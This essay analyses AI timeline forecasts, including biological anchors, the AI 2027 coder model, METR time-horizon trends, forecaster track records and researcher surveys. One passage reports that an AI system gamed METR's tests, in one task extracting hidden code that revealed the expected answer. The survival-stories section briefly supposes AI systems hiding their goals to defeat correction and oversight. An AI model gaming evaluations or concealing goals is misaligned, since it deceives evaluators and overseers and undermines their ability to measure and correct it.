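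Cotra's figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, which measured how much less computation later programs needed to match a program from 2012. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this one. She had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

If effective computation has to grow by a factor of 10¹², and it grows by a factor g each year, the number of years required is

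$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

That is about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times, which gives dates of 2042 and 2032 when counting from 2020. Cotra expected growth to slow down eventually, so her own median was later. The biological assumptions matter much less than the growth rate. If the required computation were ten times larger, the date would move by less than two years at either growth rate. Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping every anchor except the medium horizon hardly changes the result.

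The researcher Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into it in 2025, the result was 2030. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts this in the method's favour, since 2030 fits what many people in the field now expect. But the date has only been compared with other forecasts, whereas the growth rates have been checked against events. Alexander is also not a neutral judge, because he helped to write AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives very soon.

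Cotra had written out her derivation, so critics could find the faulty step and replace it. But a derived range can still be very misleading. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

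Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argues that if even pessimistic assumptions put transformative AI within this century, the model is informative without a precise date. This is a better reading of the report, but the bounds depend on the same growth rates as the median and on the assumption that current methods would work with enough computation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the approach because he expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such method had appeared as of 2026, though AI arrived faster than Cotra expected, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

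### From task lengths to a superhuman coder

Unlike Cotra, later forecasters had a measure of what AI systems could already do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had begun to publish the systems' time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used these measurements in *Timelines Forecast* to support the AI 2027 scenario.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, an AI company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The simpler of their two models has only a few main inputs. The best public system in March 2025 had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and they estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on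 tasks like METR's, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

Jurkovic's six weeks and Lifland's ten years are both working time, at 2,000 hours a year. Six weeks (strictly, a month and a half) is therefore 250 hours, which is 1,000 times 15 minutes, or about ten doublings. Ten years is 20,000 hours, or about 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes.

The forecasters also had to decide whether the doublings would keep taking 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how this changes the date when we hold everything else at the central values.

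| Horizon required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 10 years | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |

The disagreement about the required horizon shifts the forecast by more than two years if each doubling takes the same time, and by eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last. The full model adds about four months to make the system fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one because companies have better systems than they release, and allows for AI speeding up research. In April 2025 its median was 2027 for both forecasters.

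### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

The shrinking doublings have a peculiar consequence, which is easiest to see with round numbers. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the first n doublings take

$$4+3.6+3.24+\cdots=4\times\frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9}=40\,(1-0.9^n)\ \text{months}$$

Ten doublings take 26 months, twenty take 35 and fifty take 39.8. The total stays below 40 months however many doublings we add, so the time horizon becomes infinite at 40 months. A forecaster who accepts this curve must also accept that AI will reach any time horizon, even a million years, within 40 months.

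This limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Someone who began with a horizon of one second would need more doublings, but they would still fit into 40 months. The limit is the length of the first doubling divided by the fraction by which each doubling shrinks. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the limit would be 80 months, and if each took 15% less, it would be about 27. So the date depends heavily on a percentage that Lifland and Jurkovic chose but did not measure.

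The arguments for acceleration support some acceleration at some stage, but not 10% per doubling starting in March 2025. An infinite time horizon is a coherent idea, because a system that could do any software project people can do, however long, would have one. Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that learning to do two-month projects after one-month projects may be easier than learning to do two-day tasks after one-day tasks, because long projects use many of the same skills. And the horizon had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months since 2019.

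### The critique and the revisions

In 2025 a computational physicist went through the model's code and published a long critique of the model. He fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The data therefore cannot justify a date that depends on choosing one curve over the other.

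He also described what happened when another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland has since replied to this kind of test in his and Jurkovic's document, arguing that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also think acceleration less likely at that point. The reply is fair, but it means that the forecaster has to use judgement to correct for a flaw in the model's equation.

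Lifland put more weight on the second model, which starts from a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. It estimates when AI systems will match the best humans on these tasks, then adds time for everything the tasks leave out, such as working with large codebases and without automatic feedback. The critic pointed out that the simulation did not use the published curve for RE-Bench scores. It used ranges of dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, though Lifland said the curve had informed them. The other inputs were also judgements. For example, the median estimate of the time needed to learn to work without feedback was 3 months for Jurkovic, 6 for Lifland and 18 for professional forecasters at a company called FutureSearch.

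Schwarz reports in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that the overall medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. These contributors had worked on the same project and discussed the same evidence, yet the model did not lead them to agree on a date.

In reply to the critique, the forecasters agreed to several corrections but defended publishing a flawed model, saying that it let readers see where the dates came from and gave critics something to improve. Lifland had already started revising it after someone else's comments. In his May 2025 version, doubling times become more likely to shrink as tasks get longer, and the rate at which they shrink is uncertain. The simpler model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the second model's moved from December 2028 to March 2030. Most of the delay in the simpler model came from treating diminishing returns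 in research more carefully.

In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In one example, AI should have made research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The error made the median forecast about nine months too early and went unnoticed for months, even though the forecast was widely read.

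They replaced the model that month and added a note to the old one that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The new model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning a system so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

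These revisions went in both directions, as we should expect from people who respond to evidence. But the model's date is still unstable, since it moved by a year or more within a few months. Cotra has had a similar experience with shorter-term forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that her January predictions about software engineering in 2026 already seem much too conservative.

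### When AI speeds up its own development

Many early forecasts also depend on feedback, in which better AI does more of the research on AI and so produces better AI sooner. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how strong the feedback is.

Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI software 2^r times as good. The number r measures how well research pays off, and it falls if new ideas become harder to find. Suppose also that research speeds up in proportion to S^a, where S is the quality of the software. If AI workers are all that research needs, a is 1. If experiments also need scarce chips, or if people still do much of the work, a is lower. The time it takes to double the total amount of research is then multiplied, at each successive doubling, by

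$$2^{\,1-ar}$$

The process accelerates without outside help only if ar is greater than 1. For example, if r is 1.5 and a is 1, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings again fit in a finite time. If a is 0.6 instead, ar is 0.9 and each doubling takes 7% longer. AI still speeds up research here, but not by enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

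Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that AI research did not yet meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Their estimate is evidence against claims that it has already begun, but weaker evidence about 2028, because the feedback will get stronger if AI takes over more of the research and weaker if the easy discoveries run out. A forecaster who derives an early date from this feedback has to explain when the condition will be met and why.

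She also has to say how long it will hold. No real process completes infinitely many doublings, so a shortage of chips, electricity or new ideas must eventually slow it down. Even the size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range for how much a superhuman coder would speed up progress in algorithms was 2.5 to 40 times, and Jurkovic's was 2 to 20 times.

### Survival stories

Some derived forecasts concern what advanced AI will do rather than when it will arrive. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne discuss an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think at least one premise is false. The philosophers call each way a premise could be false a "survival story" and consider four.

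In the first two stories, AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because of a scientific obstacle or because people ban the research. In the other two it does, but humanity survives because the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy us, or because people can reliably detect and switch off dangerous ones. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is

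$$0.5^4\approx 6\%$$

If each of the four stories has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. To get that below 1%, one would need to give each story about a 68% chance, or be very confident in at least one of them. The argument is useful because optimists who respond to it have to say which story they believe and how strongly.

But the four stories may not cover every case. There are more than two reasons why AI might not become extremely powerful. For example, a war could destroy the chip factories, or investors could lose interest. Powerful systems with dangerous goals might keep each other in check, or might need people for a long time. The 6% is the chance that all four stories fail, so it is only an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe. If a fifth story had a 50% chance of saving humanity when the others had failed, the figure would fall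 to 3%.

The calculation can also err in the opposite direction. AI systems that hide their real goals well enough to defeat attempts to correct those goals may also defeat human oversight. Someone who gives oversight a 50% chance of working in general should give it a lower chance when she assumes that the attempts at correction have failed.

### Dates with conditions attached

Each model described here can justify a conditional claim, but not an unconditional date. The 2028 forecast is an example. Lifland and Jurkovic cite METR's finding that a system's 50% time horizon is about five times its 80% horizon. The best public system of March 2025 had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a 50% horizon of about 75 minutes. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take roughly seven more doublings. The end of 2028 was 45 months away, so the horizon will reach a month by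 then if it doubles every 6.4 months or faster on average. At 4.5 months per doubling it would get there in late 2027, and at 7 months in the spring of 2029.

This claim is well justified because it is little more than arithmetic. But it applies to METR's test tasks, and real software projects may be harder. A minister could still use it to know which number to watch and what value would prove the forecast wrong.

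The models also leave a fairly short list of questions that forecasters would have to settle before they could remove the conditions.

| Disputed input | Values forecasters have used | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 2.5 to 9 months | Tests of each new system |
| Whether doublings get shorter | 40% to 45% likely | Tests with tasks that take people weeks or months |
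| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 1.5 months, 10 years | Trials on real projects inside AI companies |
| Strength of the feedback from AI research | Strong enough for an explosion, or not yet | Comparisons of research with and without AI help |

Better reasoning alone won't settle any of these. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of its authors wrote that he would expect much earlier dates if METR's measurements showed a clearly accelerating trend. He was treating the shape of the curve as something to measure, whereas the first AI 2027 model had largely assumed it.

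## Do trends and track records carry over to AI progress?

A forecaster who distrusts such models can extend a trend instead. Time horizons have grown fairly steadily since 2019, so she can project them forward as she would the population of a growing town. She can also rely on the forecasts of people who have predicted AI progress well so far.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method. METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Its suite at the start of 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These take people from seconds to more than 20 hours. An AI system then attempts each task several times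 without help, and a program scores the results.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. Let p be the system's chance of success, t the length of the task, h the system's 50% time horizon, and β a number that measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve that METR (2026) describes is equivalent to

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

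When the task length t equals the horizon h, the odds of success are even. For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On a 24-hour task, the odds of success are then (12/24)^0.6, or about 0.66, so the system should succeed about 40% of the time. On a task that takes a working month, or 167 hours, it should succeed about 17% of the time. The last figure is a guess, because none of METR's tasks took more than 30 hours.

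A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract, so someone who already knows the code might finish much sooner.

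Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, like the one in the first AI 2027 model, but the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better.

### The choice of window

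The doubling time depends on where the line starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days for systems since 2019, 131 days for systems since 2023 and 89 days for systems since 2024. Getting from 12 hours to a working month takes

$$\log_2\frac{167}{12}\approx 3.8\ \text{doublings}$$

If the horizon doubles every 89 days from February 2026, it reaches a month about 11 months later, in January 2027. If it doubles every 131 days, it gets there in 16 months, in June 2027, and if it doubles every 196 days, it gets there in about two years, in February 2028.

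Choosing which period to fit a trend to is like choosing a reference class. The longest period has the most data but includes systems like GPT-2, which developers built very differently from today's. The shortest has the most relevant systems, but so few that small changes in the data can shift the estimated trend. When METR revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mostly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older systems and raised those for newer ones.

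The choice of window has a fairly small effect on the 2028 forecast. A horizon that starts at 12 hours reaches a month by the end of 2028 if it doubles at least every nine months. The starting point is also uncertain. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. But even a horizon that starts at 5 hours reaches a month in October 2028 if it doubles every 196 days.

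We can also check the trend against later systems. In early 2025 the best system had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of seven months, which implied a horizon of a little over 3 hours for the best system a year later. METR's estimate for that system was 12 hours, and the bottom of its confidence interval was 5 hours. Kwa and colleagues had noted that growth might have sped up since 2024, and a doubling every four months would have given 8 hours.

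*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports another trend forecast that failed in the same direction, and faster. The researchers had measured how long a task AI systems can do without writing out their reasoning, which they call the time horizon. Using data up to April 2026, they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September they tested OpenAI's new system, GPT-6 Astra, and estimated that its horizon was already between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because their tests had become too easy for the system.

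### When systems outgrow the test

METR's tests have the same problem. To measure a system's horizon, METR needs tasks that the system can do and tasks that it can't, and is running out of the second kind. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. It thinks that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. METR also has few mid-length tasks. The critique *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 that take one to four hours, the range in which the leading systems improved during 2025.

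METR's estimates depend on choices in the analysis because they rest on so few hard tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. It then tested the effect of leaving out publicly available tasks, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. A rough correction for errors in task lengths, also tested, lowered that system's horizon by 25% to 40%.

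When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more success on long tasks.

These problems affect the forecast date less than they seem to. A 20% cut in the horizon is about a third of a doubling, which delays the date by one to two months. Even halving the horizon delays it by only one doubling time. An error in the growth rate is more serious because it affects every later doubling. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, also extends METR's trend to a 167-hour month. Its error bands account for the choice of systems used to fit the trend, but not for uncertainty about METR's tasks. The paper describes its dates as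 extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace software products.

A doubling may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI systems. Difficulty rises steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

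This could have made recent growth look too fast, since the window that starts in 2024 includes systems with horizons of only a few minutes. But growth has stayed fast at horizons above 30 minutes. By Lee's figures, the best system could do 40-minute tasks in December 2024 and 12-hour tasks in February 2026. That is 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or about one every 100 days.

In June 2026 cheating made the measurement almost useless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public system METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Depending on how METR treats cheating, the system could be anywhere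 from almost four doublings short of a working month to already past it. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

### From test tasks to real projects

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the systems were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

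This matters for the 2028 forecast because a month-long software project usually requires judgement. Someone has to decide what to build, notice when the plan is wrong and ask colleagues what they want, but METR's older tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

The strongest evidence of a gap comes from inside AI companies. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published data on how often their systems succeed at tasks that employees give them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from these data that the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his correction for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's trend give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

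Some of this gap comes from whose time is measured. If a newcomer needs 100 minutes for a job that an experienced employee finishes in 10, the two measurements differ by a factor of ten. Naam accepts this but points out that the gap is larger than that. His comparison also has weaknesses. It uses extrapolated horizons because METR has no reliable measurements for the newest systems, and employees may give better systems harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

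The table shows when the 2028 forecast would come true if real projects are harder than test tasks by a constant factor. If that factor is ten, a system would need a 1,670-hour horizon on METR's tasks to have a 167-hour horizon on real projects. All the dates are projected from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026.

| How much harder real projects are | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
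|---|---|---|---|
| No harder | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 10 times | November 2027 | August 2028 | December 2029 |
| 33 times | April 2028 | April 2029 | November 2030 |

The trend therefore supports the forecast well for tasks like METR's, but how well it does so for real projects depends on the gap and the doubling time. The factor of 33 is only a rough guide, since Naam derived it for the 80% success rate and the forecast concerns 50%.

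A constant factor would at least leave the growth rate unchanged, and other tests provide some evidence for this. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours on a machine-learning benchmark, three times METR's figure, but finds a typical doubling time of 4.8 months. METR found similar growth in several other domains, although the horizons themselves were very different. These are all benchmarks, however, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If that continues, the gap will widen and even the bottom row of the table will be too early. Five months is a short period, though, and this is the measurement most worth repeating.

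### The record of AI forecasters

The oldest track record in the field, of predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, is discouraging. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 such predictions, some made as early as the 1950s. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts, and both closely resembled predictions that had already failed.

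The study is a good reason not to trust a date merely because an AI researcher gave it. It is weaker evidence that later predictions will fail, because by 2012 only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed. A 1970 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2040, for example, could not yet be tested. The early forecasters also had nothing like METR's measurements.

More recent forecasters have answered questions that could be scored within a few years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament for superforecasters and subject experts. When it scored the short-term questions in 2025, both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it an 8.6% chance. Two systems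 achieved that score in July 2025. Across this question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

The experts did better on AI, but they were still badly surprised. These four tests are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. The result is therefore closer to one large error than to four. Across all the tournament's subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

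The institute's later panel of AI experts seems to have repeated the mistake. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The AI 2027 forecasters made the opposite error at first. When they graded their scenario's predictions for 2025, they estimated that progress on the quantitative ones was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, something they expected in two years would take about three. Most of their qualitative predictions were roughly on schedule. Although they graded their own predictions, the result is credible because it was unfavorable to them.

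By November 2026 some people thought AI progress had overtaken the AI 2027 scenario. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the change to AI's contribution to the company's research. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the scenario and notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

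Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 forecast overstates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real tasks that AI can do. These assessments can all be correct, since research speed and task length are different quantities. A single grade for a scenario means little, because the scenario can be early on one quantity and late on the other.

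On Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, the median date for the "first general AI system" was around the middle of the century before the rapid progress of 2022. By July 2026, the median had moved to October 2032. Such a large change shows that the earlier median deserved little confidence, though the change isn't a mistake in itself, because good forecasters should change their minds when something surprising happens.

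Forecasts also depend on how the question defines AI's capabilities. In July 2026 the median for a "weakly general" system was August 2028, four years earlier than for the more demanding question. Another Metaculus question asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, and at one point its forecasters gave this a 96% probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed with that number but added that it meant little, because the question defined human intelligence by performance on graduate exams.

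### Does short-term accuracy predict long-term accuracy?

A minister who wants a forecast for 2035 can only consult records of forecasts whose outcomes are already known, most of which were made one to three years ahead. These records help if the understanding that produces good short-term forecasts also produces good long-term ones.

There is little direct evidence that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term forecasts. Tetlock's study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead was small and had mixed results. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so an outsider cannot settle the dispute over those risks by following the forecasters with the best records.

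We can learn little from short-term records, partly because forecasts that differ greatly over several years can differ little at first. Suppose one forecaster thinks that time horizons double every 196 days and another thinks they double every 131 days. After six months, the first expects the horizon to have grown by a factor of 1.9 and the second by a factor of 2.6. METR's measurements are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so they could hardly show who was right. After three years the difference is obvious, with forecast growth factors of 48 and 328, but the minister will have had to act by then.

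Repeating the six-month test helps only if growth stays constant. A forecaster may also be right about the next year because she knows which systems companies are about to release, but that knowledge doesn't help her forecast 2035. Short-term records can still expose forecasters who don't follow the field or are wildly overconfident, and a good record gives some support to forecasts a year or two beyond the range it covers.

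### Why track records say little about rare events

Some of the most important AI forecasts give small probabilities to disasters, and track records are especially weak evidence for these. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. The first always reports the true probability of an event. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, so her forecast for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high.

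Suppose that the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two forecasters then differ on only 1% of questions, and never by more than one percentage point. If ε is the 1% floor, the second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon}(\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp=\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}\approx 0.0000003$$

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. The expected difference under this score is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

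Luck can easily hide differences this small. If a single score has variance V, the difference between two averages over N different questions each has a standard deviation of √(2V/N). For the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of winning, the expected difference d must be about 1.64 times as large as this, which gives

$$N\approx 2V\left(\frac{1.64}{d}\right)^2$$

d is proportional to ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score, so N grows as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that each forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. Including the constants they left out raises these figures to about 2 billion and 2 trillion.

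These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels out. The better forecaster then needs only about 100,000 questions to have a 95% chance of winning, under either score. About 1,000 of those questions would be about events with a probability below 1%, and about five of those events would happen.

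That is still far more predictions than anyone has on record. Tetlock's first study collected fewer than 30,000 from all its experts together. But the number undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no one could detect a forecaster who overestimates small risks. We would need even fewer predictions if we asked only about rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated accidents, and none happens. If her probabilities were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so we would have good reason to doubt her.

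This kind of test works for aircraft crashes or dam failures because there are many similar cases. For human extinction caused by AI, the main obstacle is the lack of comparable events rather than the scoring rule, though it is also true that nobody would be left to score the forecast. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no track record can show whether 1% or one in a million is the better estimate of that risk.

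The limit also does not apply to most forecasts of AI milestones, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record on milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones. One person might give the 2028 forecast an 80% chance and another 5%. A few questions with disagreements this large would usually be enough to tell who is the better forecaster, provided the outcomes are independent. AI milestones often aren't independent, because one unexpectedly good system can bring forward a dozen of them at once.

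## Is agreement among AI experts evidence?

A minister who cannot determine a date from the models or the trends can ask what AI researchers as a group expect. Survey organisers have asked thousands of them, and newspapers often report the answers as the view of the field.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two surveys went to people who had recently published at two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal and, according to its *FAQ*, wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find. It contacted about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778, or 15%, answered.

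AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, that 2,052 replied (10%), and that 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake.

The main question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three estimates, such as the years by which she thinks this has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's estimates, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

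Other respondents are asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the 50% dates for both questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives the occupation dates for 2022 and 2023, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the one for 2016.

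| Year of answers | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18.

### Every task, or every occupation?

In 2024, the survey's forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 56 years later than its date for every task, though the two should be nearly the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because the survey's questions are about what machines could do, not what employers will have adopted.

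AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent to one of the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted herself. But random assignment also means the two groups should hold much the same views, so the wording must have caused most of the gap. The respondents' combined forecasts are incoherent in the same way as those of a forecaster who thinks an event is more likely by 2027 than by 2028.

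Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, to go unused for several generations. Probably few of them do. The people who answered about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as surgeon or lawyer, may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

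The gap between the two dates has narrowed, from 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but it is still far larger than the change in either date between 2023 and 2024 (5 and 18 years). A minister who hears that researchers expect human-level AI by 2042 should also know that they gave 2098 when the question was worded differently, and that the survey doesn't show which date is the better guide.

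Wording matters even more for small risks. The AI Impacts FAQ describes an experiment in which other researchers told people the odds of some unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance of human extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who have not. These are good reasons to think that its respondents were not just confused about percentages, but they don't show that 5% is closer to the truth than one in ten million.

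### Who answers, and who is asked

A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who were not worried about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. With low response rates, even a moderate difference of this kind matters. In 2024, 51% of respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 10% or more. If only 30% of the researchers who did not respond would have said the same, the figure for everyone invited would be

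$$0.1\times 51\%+0.9\times 30\%\approx 32\%$$

AI Impacts has several replies, mostly based on the 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left when they saw the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk, 5%, as everyone else.

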